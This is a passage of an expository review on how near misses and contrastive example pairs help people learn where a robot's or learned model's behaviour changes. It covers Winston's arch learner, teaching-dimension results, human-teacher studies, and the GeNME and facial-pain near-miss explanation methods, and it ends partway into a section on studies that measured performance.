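# Near-miss and contrastive examples for showing people where a robot's behaviour changes

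## What it means to know where a robot's behaviour changes

People who live or work with robots form their expectations mostly by watching them. An owner who has seen a robot vacuum turn back at the top of the stairs and roll over a door sill has to guess what it will do at the step down into the living room. Booth, Sharma and colleagues, in *Revisiting Human-Robot Teaching and Learning Through the Lens of Human Concept Learning*, call these expectations a conceptual model, and point out that people form one whether or not they think about it. An engineer who has to certify a delivery robot is in the same position with more at stake. She can watch only a small part of what the robot does and must predict the rest, and research on near misses and contrasts is about which part to show her.

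She is trying to predict the robot's policy, the learned or programmed rule that maps each situation the robot may be in to an action. Narayan's (2025) thesis, *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, gives the example of a vacuum whose policy includes reversing when it meets stairs. Engineers often derive a policy from a reward function, a score that they build or train the robot to maximise. Narayan's vacuum gains a lot for picking up dirt and loses a lot for falling down stairs, so it may take a cautious route to dirt near the top step. The reward weights set how much each feature of a situation adds to or subtracts from the score. In the simplest and most common form, the reward is a weighted sum, R = w · φ, where φ lists the features and w the weights.

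The vacuum's action changes somewhere between the door sill and the staircase. A policy's boundary is the set of situations where a small change alters the robot's action. A concept also has a boundary, where a small change alters whether something counts as an example of it.

### A vacuum at a ledge

Suppose the vacuum backs away from any ledge deeper than 3 cm and drives over anything shallower, but its owner believes the limit is 10 cm. The owner wrongly expects it to drive over every ledge between 3 and 10 cm deep, and correctly predicts what it does at all other depths. If the ledges it meets are spread evenly in depth from 0 to 50 cm, that 7 cm band contains 14 percent of them, so the owner predicts 86 percent of cases correctly.

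A reward function can produce the same limit. Suppose the robot gains 6 points for reaching the floor beyond a ledge, loses 2 points for each centimetre of the ledge's depth, and gets nothing for backing away. Crossing a ledge d centimetres deep then scores higher than backing away as long as 6 − 2d is above zero, so the robot crosses ledges up to 3 cm deep. An owner who thinks the penalty is 0.6 points per centimetre will put the limit at 10 cm. People can therefore misjudge the boundary because they misjudge a weight in the reward function, and several of the robot studies treat the mistake that way.

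Now suppose the owner sees two examples, in which the vacuum drives across a flat floor and backs away from a staircase with 18 cm steps. The owner expected both results. They fit any limit between 0 and 18 cm, including 10 cm, so the owner's false belief doesn't change.

Now suppose the owner instead sees the vacuum cross a 2.9 cm ledge and back away from a 3.1 cm ledge, after expecting it to cross both. Only limits between 2.9 and 3.1 cm fit this pair, so whichever one the owner settles on will be wrong for at most 0.2 percent of ledges. The owner needs both examples, because the 3.1 cm ledge alone would rule out a limit of 10 cm but leave every limit from zero up to 3.1 cm possible.

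This is a household version of a standard result. *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2014) uses a single threshold on a line to show how much a good teacher can reduce the number of examples a learner needs. The teacher gives only the two examples closest to the true boundary.

The concept "ledges the vacuum will cross" can illustrate the field's terms. A negative example is one that does not belong to the concept or, where the lesson is about behaviour, something the robot would not choose to do. The staircase and the 3.1 cm ledge are both negative examples, but only the ledge is a near miss, a negative example that differs from a positive one in one or very few important respects. The term goes back to Patrick Winston's 1970 program for learning concepts such as "arch". Rabold, Siebers and Schmid (2021), in *Generating Contrastive Explanations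 for Inductive Logic Programming*, describe a near miss as an example outside the concept that overlaps strongly with examples inside it, and call examples like the staircase far misses. The 2.9 and 3.1 cm ledges form a contrastive pair, two closely matched examples with different outcomes, when a teacher presents them together or one after the other.

The two ledges need to match in everything except depth. If the shallower one were bare wood in daylight and the deeper one carpet in the dark, the owner could not tell whether depth, surface or light had changed the robot's behaviour. When a concept requires several features at once, the teaching procedure that Cakmak and Thomaz describe changes one relevant feature at a time, so that each negative example shows that the changed feature matters.

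The ledge example also makes boundary pairs look more effective than they may be in other cases, because the owner already knows that depth is what matters. In *How Do Humans Teach*, Khan, Zhu and Mutlu analysed a learner who might be attending to any of many features. That learner does better on average if the first two examples are extreme. People also seem to start with extreme examples when they teach. Khan and colleagues had 31 people teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. None of them started near their own dividing line, and 20 started with the object they had rated easiest to grasp. Most said they had wanted to begin with clear examples.

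### Overall accuracy and accuracy near the boundary

The 86 percent score depends on the ledges used in the test as well as on what the owner believes. If the test uses only ledges between 1 and 5 cm, the same belief scores 50 percent, no better than tossing a coin. In a house where every step is 5 cm deep, the owner is wrong every time.

Tests that sample situations at random tend to miss gaps in a person's knowledge of where a robot's behaviour changes. In the user study of *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (2024), people predicted a robot's action from five random positions on a grid. That is a reasonable check of general familiarity, but an owner who is wrong on 14 percent of ledges has a 47 percent chance (0.86 to the fifth power) of a perfect score on five random ones. Summary statistics have the same weakness. In *Establishing Appropriate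 Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) imagine a passenger who hears that a self-driving car has covered more than a million miles without causing an accident, but who still doesn't know which situations the car can't handle.

Some researchers split their tests by difficulty. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) had people watch a few demonstrations by a simulated robot and then predict its path in new settings. People predicted the path correctly in 86 percent of the easy settings, 71 percent of the medium ones and 40 percent of the hard ones. A single average, about 66 percent, would have hidden this spread. A test counted as hard when few of the reward weights that a learner might still have in mind would produce the robot's actual path. This differs from closeness to a boundary, but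 the two are related because both pick out cases where a slightly wrong belief gives a wrong prediction.

The choice of score matters too. Lee and colleagues marked each predicted path as optimal or not. Narayan did the same and also computed regret, which is how much less reward the predicted path earns than the path the robot would take. Under the point scheme above, an owner who predicts that the vacuum will cross a 3.5 cm ledge has a regret of 1 point. For a 9 cm ledge, the regret is 12 points. Unlike a right-or-wrong mark, regret separates small misjudgements from large ones. But regret is small close to a boundary of this kind, because the two actions earn nearly the same reward there, so low regret is weak evidence that someone knows where the boundary lies.

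### Measured and felt understanding

All of these scores are measured understanding, meaning how well people predict or identify what the robot does, checked against its real behaviour. In simulated worlds, researchers usually ask people to predict the robot's path. With filmed robots, multiple choice is easier. Participants in *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) watched clips of about ten seconds and picked the robot's next move from a list that included turning left, turning right and stopping.

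Huang and colleagues used a more practical test. They showed people a situation and asked whether they would take control from the robot. Answering well requires some idea of where the robot will go wrong, which is what a supervisor needs to know. The answers also depend on temperament, since a cautious person may take over even from a robot she expects to act correctly.

Felt understanding is how well people say they understand, and researchers measure it with rating scales. Lee and colleagues asked people how informative the demonstrations had been and, after each test, how confident they were in their answer. Narayan asked after each demonstration or test whether it had improved the person's understanding. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, makes the same distinction using the terms objective and subjective understanding, and cites rating items such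 as "I understand this decision algorithm".

People's sense that they understand a system is worth distinguishing from their ability to predict its behaviour, because the two can differ. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict which of two classes a simulated AI would assign to a curve, with a heatmap marking the part of the curve behind the decision. The researchers shifted the heatmap off target by different amounts. When it covered only 55 percent of the right region, people scored 52.5 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, yet 37 percent of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Across all conditions, ratings and scores were only weakly correlated, with average correlations of at most 0.24.

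This study did not involve robots or near misses. Among people who saw fully correct heatmaps, the correlations rose to between 0.28 and 0.43, so ratings can be some guide to what people know. However, *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) found that people's ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict how much it helped them anticipate a model's output.

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that ratings measure only users' opinions, and they want researchers to measure behaviour as well. Prediction tests are also flawed. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020) suggests that people who must predict an AI's decision have to study the explanation closely to answer, while people using the AI to get something done may not bother.

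Questionnaires about felt understanding often also measure effort and trust, which are easy to mistake for it. Lee and colleagues asked about mental effort separately from informativeness, and Narayan asked people whether learning had been taxing. People can find a lesson hard and still feel that they understood it. Trust can also differ from understanding. An owner who learns which ledges a robot vacuum will fall off understands it better but has reason to trust it less. Baer and colleagues treat trust and understanding as distinct constructs, and *Do Robots Need Body Language?* uses separate questions for people's predictions, their confidence in those predictions and their trust in the robot. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) has separate items for trusting the robot to do a task alone, feeling comfortable with it at home, and having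 enough information to judge it. So if people report more effort or less trust after seeing a set of examples, that does not show that they felt they understood less.

### The claim, and which studies bear on it

The robot does what the owner expects at both the floor and the staircase, but not at one of the two ledges. After seeing only the floor and the staircase, the owner might well feel surer while still holding the false belief. Narayan noticed something similar while piloting her study, where people often rated a test as more informative when it confirmed what they already believed.

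The claim to test is that people who see near misses and contrasts feel they understand the robot less, but predict its behaviour better near the boundary, than people who see more ordinary examples. A study that collects only ratings of understanding can test only the first part, and a study that scores only overall accuracy may not test the second part at all. The claim is wrong for a given case if ratings and boundary accuracy rise together, or if ratings fall and predictions do not improve.

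Robot researchers seldom use the term "near miss", so a search for relevant studies has to include other terms. Huang and colleagues write about critical states, Lee and colleagues about counterfactuals, and Narayan about erroneous examples. In *Varying How We Teach*, Horter, Glassman and colleagues (2023) use the term "contrast" for what they add to a lesson. Booth and colleagues reviewed 35 papers on teaching and learning between humans and robots and found that all of them used some principle from theories of human concept learning, such as contrast, although the researchers had not consulted those theories.

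A study is therefore relevant, whatever terms it uses, if the researchers chose examples to show where the action, the verdict or the outcome would change, and then recorded what the learner could do or how the learner felt about it. Film of a robot failing at a slightly harder version of a job it does well qualifies, but film of it doing the original job well does not. Winston's learner was a program, so only the criterion about performance can apply to it.

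## Winston's arch program and the value of examples at the boundary

Winston's (1970) doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, describes a program that learns concepts from labelled arrangements of toy blocks. His standard example was the arch. Minsky and Papert (1971), in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, go through a lesson of four scenes, two of them near misses, that leaves the program with a usable definition.

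### Four scenes

The program first turns a drawing into a network. Each block becomes a node, and labelled arrows between the nodes record relations such as one block supporting or touching another. Winston built in the ability to detect these relations, so the program doesn't have to learn them. Two arches that look different in a drawing can produce the same network, because the network records only the relations between blocks.

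The first scene shows two upright bricks with a third lying across them. The teacher labels it an arch, and the program stores the network under that name. The network does not yet distinguish the features that make this an arch from those that happen to be true of it.

In the second scene, the uprights are pressed together. The program compares the new network with those in its memory, which include tables and towers as well as the arch. The arch is the closest match, so the program provisionally classifies the scene as an arch. It also records how the two networks differ. The main difference is that the uprights in the new scene touch. When the teacher says that this is not an arch, the program marks that contact as forbidden.

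In the third scene the top block no longer rests on the uprights, and the teacher again says this is not an arch. The missing support is now the most prominent difference, so the program marks support as required.

In the fourth scene, a wedge replaces the brick on top, and the teacher accepts the structure as an arch. The program now has to loosen its description, so it replaces "brick" with the smallest class it has that contains both bricks and wedges, which is "prism". If the top had been a pyramid, the smallest class would have been "object", which covers every block. The program ends up defining an arch as a prism supported by two upright blocks that do not touch.

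Winston (2010), in *Lecture 15*, taught the same method to MIT students with coloured blocks. After an arch with a white top and one with a red top, the program records that the top may be either colour. If the next arch has a blue top and those are the only three colours in the world, the program drops the colour requirement. In this scheme, positive examples always loosen the description, and near misses always tighten it.

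Positive examples can't tighten the definition, because they can't show that a feature they all share is essential. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Mega-R7. Near Misses, Arch Learning*, a class for the same course, illustrates this with lamps. If every lamp so far has been blue, the colour may be a coincidence, but if an otherwise identical red one turns out not to count, blue becomes a requirement.

### Negative examples with many differences

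Like the vacuum's owner, Winston's program needs closely matched examples because it cannot determine which of several differences matters. If the scene with the touching uprights had also had a wedge on top, the program might have forbidden wedges and so misclassified the fourth scene. *A Survey of Induction Algorithms for Machine Learning* (Porter, 1983) gives this ambiguity as a reason Winston allowed only near misses as negative examples. In the version that MIT OpenCourseWare teaches, the program makes no change after a rejected example with two or more differences. An accepted example can differ in any number of ways, because the teacher's label shows that all the differences are harmless.

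A negative example quickly loses value as it changes more features. Suppose a concept requires an unknown combination of features, and every combination is equally likely. A negative example that changes one of the features in doubt rules out every combination without that feature, which is half of them. If it changes two, it rules out only the combinations without either, which is a quarter. If it changes five, it rules out about 3 percent.

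A negative example can also be useless because the learner already excludes it. In the lamp lesson, the program already accepts only lamps between 11 and 24 inches tall when the teacher rejects a 60-inch lamp, so the rejection changes nothing. The vacuum's owner learned nothing from the staircase for the same reason.

### The teacher's burden

In Winston's system, whoever chooses the near misses must know what the program has learned so far. Porter traces several weaknesses to this requirement. The program keeps a single description and does not check each change against earlier examples, so the description can contradict them. The same examples in a different order can produce a different concept, and wrong labels are a serious problem. Minsky and Papert acknowledged the problem with order, which they thought could put a program or a child "irreparably off the track".

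The lamp example shows how the damage happens. Once the program has accepted an incandescent and a fluorescent lamp, it generalizes to the class "light source", which also includes sodium lamps, even though it was given no examples of those. It keeps no record of earlier examples, so it cannot return to the narrower description. If sodium lamps don't belong, the teacher has to supply a near miss that excludes them.

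The descriptions are also hand-made. Minsky and Papert say that support and contact should outrank colour and exact shape when the subject is building with blocks, and that another subject might need a different ranking. Which examples count as near misses therefore depends on choices the programmer made before the lesson. *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses* (2015) adds that Winston's system could hold only one description per concept and was tested only on scenes of blocks.

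Young, Plotkin and Linz (1977), in *Analysis of an Extended Concept-Learning Task*, showed that the order of examples need not affect the outcome. Their algorithm keeps two descriptions as bounds. The lower bound covers only what the positive examples have shown to belong, and the upper bound covers everything the negative examples have not yet ruled out. Each kind of example can move only its own bound.

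After one example of an arch with a brick on top, the lower bound for the top block is "brick" and the upper bound is "object". A second arch, with a wedge on top, raises the lower bound to "prism". A near miss with a pyramid on top lowers the upper bound to "prism" as well, so the top block must be a prism. Showing the pyramid before the wedge gives the same answer.

A negative example with two differences can still temporarily mislead this algorithm. If a rejected scene has touching uprights and a red top, the algorithm may attribute the rejection to colour and restrict the top to white. A later arch with a red top would then push the lower bound above the upper one, and the algorithm would have to revise its choice. It would not have made the mistake if the red-topped arch had come earlier. Young and colleagues state the general result that the algorithm never has to back up when all the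 positive examples come before the negative ones.

Two bounds also show how much is still unknown. Porter makes this point about LEX, a program by Tom Mitchell and colleagues that searches between two bounds in a similar way. The distance between the bounds indicates how far to trust a partly learned concept, and if the bounds cross, some of the examples were wrong. Winston's program has no equivalent, because a single description looks the same whether the evidence for it is sparse or complete.

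### Near misses without a teacher

Minsky and Papert imagined a child learning about arches on their own, by building an obstacle for a toy car. The car can't drive through an arch whose uprights are pressed together, and a pile with no supported top is too easy. But the child has to work out why each attempt failed, and Minsky and Papert thought four attempts would probably not be enough.

In *Learning concepts from sketches via analogical generalization and near-misses*, McLure, Friedman and Forbus (2010) present a program that finds its own near misses. They made 44 sketches of arches, bridges, triangles, squares and the bones of arms and legs, including 16 lookalikes such as false arches. For each labelled sketch, the program searches its memory for a similar one with the opposite label. If the two match closely enough, it records whatever only the positive example has as a possible requirement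 and whatever only the negative example has as a possible prohibition. The program can also hold several descriptions of one concept, so suspension bridges and beam bridges don't have to fit the same description.

This procedure allows more than one difference and treats them all as important, which produces some false rules. In one case the program compared an arch with a wedge on top to a false arch with touching supports and an ordinary block on top, and inferred that every arch needs a wedge. It dropped that rule after it was shown an arch with a block on top.

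The researchers trained the program on 33 sketches and tested it on the other 11, rotating the sketches until it had classified all 44. It was right 79 percent of the time using similarity alone and 86 percent with near misses, a net gain of three sketches. With near misses, it wrongly accepted two lookalikes instead of eight, but wrongly rejected four genuine members instead of one. The researchers compared each version with chance, not with the other version.

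### Two examples or five hundred

Computer scientists who study teaching usually measure how few examples a learner could need by the teaching dimension. This is the smallest number of labelled examples that rules out every concept but the right one, for the hardest concept in the class. Khan and colleagues note that it is two for a row of objects divided at a single point. On a continuous range, such as ledge depths, two examples on opposite sides of the dividing point locate it to within the distance between them.

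Random examples do much worse. If n of them are placed uniformly at random on a line of length 1, the nearest example on each side of the dividing point is about 1/(n + 1) away on average, which leaves a total uncertainty of about 2/(n + 1). For a dividing point at position θ, the exact average is (2 − θⁿ⁺¹ − (1 − θ)ⁿ⁺¹)/(n + 1), which is close to 2/(n + 1) unless n is small or θ is near an end.

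For the vacuum, the ledges of 2.9 and 3.1 cm leave an uncertainty of 0.2 cm on a 50 cm scale, or 0.004 of its length. Setting 2/(n + 1) equal to 0.004 gives n = 499, so an owner who watched the vacuum at random ledges would need about 500 of them to reduce the uncertainty as much as this pair does.

An owner who could choose the ledges would need far fewer, only eight if they always tested the middle of the range still in doubt. But Cakmak and Thomaz (2010), in *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, point out that a learner who picks the examples can never learn faster than one with an ideal teacher. The learner has to search for the boundary, which the teacher already knows.

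For a learner who doesn't yet know which feature matters, Khan and colleagues calculated how far apart the first two examples should be. In their model every feature runs from 0 to 1, and the true rule is a threshold at 0.5 on one of them. The learner picks at random from all the single-feature thresholds that fit the examples so far. The teacher shows a positive example at position a on the relevant feature and a negative one at 1 − a. If c is the total width of the thresholds that still fit on irrelevant features, the learner's expected error is

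(2(a − ½)² + c) / (2(2a − 1 + c)),

and it is smallest when a = (1 − c + √(c² + 2c))/2.

With no irrelevant features, c is zero and the best value of a is 0.5, right at the boundary. With one irrelevant feature, c averages about a third, which moves the best pair out to 0.77 and 0.23. With nine, the best pair is at 0.94 and 0.06. The best pair widens because a threshold on an irrelevant feature is wrong half the time, while even a badly placed threshold on the relevant feature usually does better. A wide pair leaves more thresholds on the relevant feature consistent with the examples, so the learner is more likely to pick one of them.

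The advantage of extreme examples fades as the lesson goes on. An irrelevant feature seldom matches several labels by chance, so such features soon drop out. With ten features and equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the best choices for the ninth and tenth examples are at about 0.55 and 0.45. The model therefore also supports using boundary pairs, but at the end of a lesson.

### How people teach robots

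Khan and colleagues developed the model to explain how people had taught in their experiment, in which none of the 31 participants began near the boundary. Participants had laid out photographs of objects along a ruler according to how easy each was to grasp with one hand. They then held up cards one at a time to a humanoid robot and said whether the object was graspable. The robot followed their movements with its gaze but learned nothing, and the researchers didn't tell participants that it wasn't learning. Participants used about eight cards on average and never more than 15.

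Fourteen people used what the researchers call the extreme strategy, starting at the two ends and working inwards, as the model recommends. Another 14 moved along the row from one side to the other, which the model does not explain. The remaining three showed only graspable objects. The even split is approximate because the researchers separated the two larger groups mostly by whether the first two cards had different labels, and reassigned two people by hand.

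The three people who gave no negative examples were all among the 16 who could talk freely to the robot, rather than the 15 who could say only "graspable" or "not graspable". Khan and colleagues suspect that the three thought they had already stated the rule and saw no need for counterexamples.

Cakmak and Thomaz measured how far people fall short of an ideal teacher. In their first experiment, 24 people taught a robot called Simon the concept "house" using pairs of paper shapes, one above the other. Each pair has six features (the colour, shape and size of each piece), and three of them matter, because a house is a pink triangle above a square.

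An ideal teacher needs five examples. After one house, 64 rules remain possible, since each of the six features may or may not matter. A second house that changes all three irrelevant features leaves eight rules. Three near misses, each changing one relevant feature, then reduce these to four, two and one. The positive examples come first, which is also the order in which Young and colleagues' algorithm never has to back up.

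Of the 24 people, 22 began with a house. Only two gave the robot a house that changed all the irrelevant features at once, and only about a third of the negative examples halved the remaining possibilities, as a good near miss should. Six people taught the robot the single correct rule, and they needed about 11 examples on average.

In a second experiment, Cakmak and Thomaz explained the ideal strategy to ten people, who then taught a simulated Simon. One carried it out in five examples. Seven followed the instructions for positive examples, but most made mistakes with the near misses. They correctly changed a single feature and then gave that feature another value instead of moving on to the next one. Simon still learned faster from this group than from ten people who had been told only to use as few examples as possible.

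Near misses explain only part of the ideal lesson's speed. Simon classifies by majority vote among the rules that remain, and it already classifies every arrangement correctly after the lesson's two positive examples. The three near misses only eliminate the rival rules, which helps somewhat because Simon answers "I don't know" when the rules disagree strongly. For this learner, near misses reduced doubt without improving accuracy, whereas the claim about people is that near misses improve their predictions while leaving them feeling less sure.

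### When the learner is a person

In all this work the learner is a machine, or in Khan and colleagues' experiment a machine that only appeared to learn, and people are the teachers. The results show how much a learner can gain from a well-chosen example if it uses the example perfectly, and they concern only prediction.

Robot owners and supervisors have to learn rather than teach. One advantage of this is that a program that has the robot's rule can compute near misses, which people are poor at inventing. Researchers have generated near misses for human readers this way.

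Other assumptions in Winston's program don't hold for a robot's owner. The program treats every label as final, but an owner who sees the vacuum refuse a 3.1 cm ledge may blame a dirty sensor, or forget the refusal by the following week. The programmer also gives the program its list of relations, while a person has to notice the relevant feature unaided. An owner across the room may not see a 2 mm difference between two ledges, and so sees the robot do different things in what looks like the same place.

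People also start with existing beliefs. The vacuum's owner already believes the limit is 10 cm. A refusal at 5 cm would contradict that belief as surely as one at 3.1 cm, and the difference would be easier to see. In his lecture, Winston says a teacher should know where a student's knowledge ends, and should explain a mistake when the student has everything needed to understand it. He adds that a third grader with a small memory may need the examples one at a time, while a computer can take them all at once.

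Khan and colleagues cite one experiment with human learners. McCandliss and colleagues trained Japanese listeners to tell the English sounds "r" and "l" apart, using synthetic sounds that ranged from one to the other. The listeners learned better when the training started with exaggerated versions, far from the boundary.

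## Near misses generated to explain a learned concept to people

Winston's teacher chose near misses to teach a program what an arch was. GeNME, an algorithm by Rabold and colleagues, instead starts from a rule that a machine has already learned and searches for near misses to show a person. The rule comes from inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that derives logical rules from examples and known facts. Because the rule is made up of separate conditions, GeNME can alter one and look for an example that fits the altered rule.

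### Kate's grandfather

The main illustration is a family of ten people. The machine has learned that A is B's grandfather if A is male and is a parent of some person C, who is a parent of B:

grandfather(A, B) ← male(A), parent(A, C), parent(C, B)

Ian is Kate's grandfather because all the conditions hold when A is Ian, C is Tom and B is Kate. Logicians call this assignment of individuals to variables a substitution, written θ.

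GeNME looks for a near miss by replacing a condition with its opposite. Swapping "male" for "female" in the rule for grandfathers gives a rule for grandmothers. GeNME then searches for people who satisfy the altered rule but not the original one, and finds Tom's mother, Jodie. The near-miss explanation is the altered rule with the new names filled in, which means that Jodie is not Kate's grandfather because she is female.

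The substitution θ′ puts Jodie in Ian's place and leaves Tom and Kate where they were. Rabold and colleagues define the degree of a near miss as the number of assignments that change, |θ \ θ′|, so Jodie has degree 1. GeNME can also swap "parent" for "child" in both places, which gives a rule for grandsons. The near miss is then Tom's son Mat, who is Ian's grandson, not his grandfather. A changes to Mat and B to Ian, while C is still Tom, so the degree is 2.

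The family contains 96 pairs who are not grandfather and grandchild. GeNME picks eight of them as near misses, and only one pair, Jodie and Kate, has degree 1. Kate's other grandmother, Lynn, has degree 2 because she is related to Kate through Kate's mother, Charlie, so both A and C change. But Lynn and Jodie both fail to be Kate's grandfather for the same reason, that they are women. The degree therefore measures distance from the example GeNME started with, as well as distance from the concept.

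### Which changes count as small

GeNME treats arches the same way. In this version, an arch is a wedge resting on two brick pillars that do not touch. A structure with the same wedge but touching pillars has degree 1, because only the structure itself changes. A structure with touching pillars and a brick for a roof has degree 3, because the structure, the roof block and the roof's shape all change. Rabold and colleagues call the degree 3 structure a far miss.

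GeNME can make only the swaps listed by whoever sets it up, so this list determines which near misses can appear. The researchers prefer swaps between opposites, such as male and female, to negating any condition, because "not large" could mean small or medium. Their list for arches covered contact and support but not shape, so GeNME could not produce a near miss showing that the roof must be a wedge, as the learned rule requires.

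The list can also hide a mistake in what the machine has learned. Suppose the rule for "grandfather" wrongly requires C to be male too. Alan, the father of Kate's mother, would then not count as Kate's grandfather, because her mother is a woman. Swapping the second "male" for "female" would produce Alan as a near miss, and anyone who saw him would realise that the rule was wrong. The researchers discuss a rule like this one, but they would allow the swap only for the grandfather himself, because his is the only sex that matters to the ordinary meaning of the word. That restriction makes sense for teaching someone what a grandfather is, but it rules out the most useful near miss for an engineer who wants to know what a machine has learned.

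When a swap produces too many near misses, the degree can be used to narrow them down. In another test, the rule counted a file as irrelevant if the same folder held a newer file of the same type. Replacing "newer" with "older" turned 68 of the 80 files that didn't fit the rule into near misses. Only one had degree 1, and it was a newer file of the same type in the same folder.

GeNME chooses only among individuals already in its data. If Jodie were missing from the family records, Kate's grandfather would have no near miss of degree 1. The search is also slow because the number of possible substitutions grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ten people and three variables allow 999 alternative substitutions.

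### What people preferred

Rabold and colleagues then asked people how helpful they found near misses. They recruited 151 people online and excluded those who took ten minutes or less or failed an attention check, which left 73. Each participant imagined explaining "grandfather" to Kate, who had grown up with different family terms, and showing a five-year-old son what an arch was.

Participants compared four types of explanation. For "grandfather", the rule was that a grandfather is a male parent of one of your parents, the example was Ian, the near miss was Jodie and the far miss was Mat. For the arch, they compared a rule in words, a picture of an arch, and pictures of the structures with degrees 1 and 3.

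The 73 participants first saw every pairing of the four types of explanation and chose the more helpful one each time. As the researchers had expected, most preferred the near miss to the far miss, 65 of them for "grandfather" and 58 for the arch. The researchers had also correctly predicted that people would favour the rule for family relations and the example for arches, which are easier to show than to describe. For "grandfather", 51 people preferred the rule, and for the arch, 58 preferred the example.

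Near misses did badly against rules and examples. Each type of explanation appeared in half of the comparisons, so none could win more than 50 percent of all choices. For "grandfather", the rule won 43 percent, the example 37, the near miss 17 and the far miss 3. For the arch, the example won 45 percent, the rule 30, the near miss 18 and the far miss 8. Most of the near miss's wins came against the far miss. It won only about one in 15 of its comparisons with the rule or the example for "grandfather", and about one in seven for the arch.

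Near misses did better when combined with another explanation. Participants also compared pairs of explanations, and each pair could receive at most a third of the choices. For the arch, the example with the near miss (a contrastive pair) came first with 27 percent, just ahead of the rule with the example at 25 percent. For "grandfather", the rule with the example received 32 percent and the contrastive pair only 19 percent.

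### What people rated helpful for seeing a concept's limits

Finally, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well each explanation served three purposes. The researchers expected the near miss to score highest for showing what lies outside the concept.

| Concept | Purpose | Rule | Example | Near miss | Far miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | Understanding the concept in general | 4.97 | 4.52 | 2.93 | 2.19 |
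| Grandfather | Understanding why an example belongs | 4.14 | 4.70 | 2.49 | 2.37 |
| Grandfather | Understanding what does not belong | 2.95 | 2.62 | 4.30 | 3.67 |
| Arch | Understanding the concept in general | 4.45 | 4.70 | 2.70 | 2.36 |
| Arch | Understanding why an example belongs | 4.56 | 4.27 | 2.74 | 2.38 |
| Arch | Understanding what does not belong | 3.25 | 2.73 | 3.95 | 3.82 |

The near miss scored highest for that purpose with both concepts. Its lead over the far miss was clear for "grandfather", but the small gap for the arch could easily be chance (p = 0.29). The far misses were also fairly near, since GeNME produced them from the same permitted swaps. A more distant example, such as a tower of blocks, might have scored much lower.

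The rule's low scores for showing what does not belong are odd, because the rule alone is enough to classify every case, including Jodie's. People may have rated how directly an explanation pointed to a limit of the concept, rather than how much they could work out from it.

The study did not test whether near misses improve classification. No participant had to decide whether a new structure was an arch, or whether two new people were grandfather and grandchild. Most participants presumably already knew what a grandfather was and were judging what would help Kate, so they were not rating their own understanding. Rabold and colleagues think that near misses can help people avoid false positives, but their evidence shows only that people expect near misses to be helpful.

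In *Cases are King*, Gates, Leake and Wilkerson found that people judging a machine's decisions rated a contrastive pair of cases lower than a single similar case. They showed 89 people predictions about whether a drinker leaving a pub was over the legal limit for driving. The system based each prediction on the most similar past case. Participants sometimes saw only that case and sometimes saw the most similar case on each side of the limit. Participants found the pair less convincing and said they would trust the system less after seeing it, by roughly 0.3 points on a five-point scale. They also rated the pair lower as information for assessing the decision, but this difference was significant only after the researchers adjusted for wrong predictions and for how similar the cases were.

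That fits the idea that contrasts feel less helpful, but Gates and colleagues chose cases where about half of the predictions were wrong and did not tell participants which. Participants may therefore have been right to be less convinced. They gave only ratings, so the study could not show whether the second case helped them spot the errors.

### Telling pain from disgust

Near misses could be useful in medicine, where staff sometimes have to judge from the face alone whether a sedated patient or one with dementia is in pain. Facial expressions of pain are easy to confuse with those of disgust. In *Explaining with Attribute-based and Relational Near Misses*, Finzel, Kuhn and colleagues (2023) explained a program's classification of a recording of pain by contrasting the recording with the most similar one of disgust. They selected near misses from real recordings because an invented combination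 of facial movements might never occur on a real face.

The program learned rules from videos in which experts had labelled the facial movements. One rule classifies a recording as pain if the person lowers the brows, raises the cheeks and tightens the eyelids. The researchers reduced each recording to the set of features that the learned rules had used, and compared these sets using the Jaccard index and the overlap coefficient. For sets A and B, the Jaccard index, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, is the number of shared features divided by the total number of distinct features in the two sets. The overlap coefficient, |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|), divides by the size of the smaller set instead. The explanation then lists the features that differ.

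With the Jaccard index, explanations averaged 4.5 in length for near misses and 6.7 for far misses, the least similar recordings. With the overlap coefficient, the averages were 4.7 and 6.2. Shorter explanations for near misses are almost guaranteed, because recordings with more in common usually have fewer differences to list, though Finzel and colleagues count them as a success. But when they used all the timing relations in each recording, including those that the learned rules ignored, the overlap coefficient gave longer explanations for near misses than for far misses, about 70 against 57. A likely reason is that the coefficient gives a perfect score whenever one set contains the other, however many extra features the larger set has.

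The program also learned rules about timing, for example that a person in pain starts lowering the brows before closing the eyes and that the two movements overlap. The researchers found no near misses for these rules, because the rules for pain and for disgust had no features in common. They take this as a sign that timing separates the two expressions. But the timing rules for disgust covered only 42 of the 93 disgust recordings, leaving out more than half of the expressions that staff might mistake for pain.

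Finzel and colleagues were still planning experiments on whether the explanations help people learn. The same group at the University of Bamberg later applied a similar method to pictures of teapots and vases, in *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025). They again measured explanation length, assuming that shorter explanations are easier to understand. A typical explanation listed 17 features when they used only the most relevant ones, and about 100 with the least relevant. Even 17 features is a lot to take in, and no one tested whether people could use the explanations.

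### Studies that measured performance

GeNME and the pain study both take their near misses only from existing data. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) tested the effect of a similar restriction in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*. In their study, 100 people played a game in which they chose plants to feed to aliens, without knowing which of the five kinds were nutritious. After every two choices, players saw what they could have fed the aliens for a better result. One group saw the smallest change that would have worked. The other saw only alternatives from the training data for the game's model, which were usually further from the player's choice.

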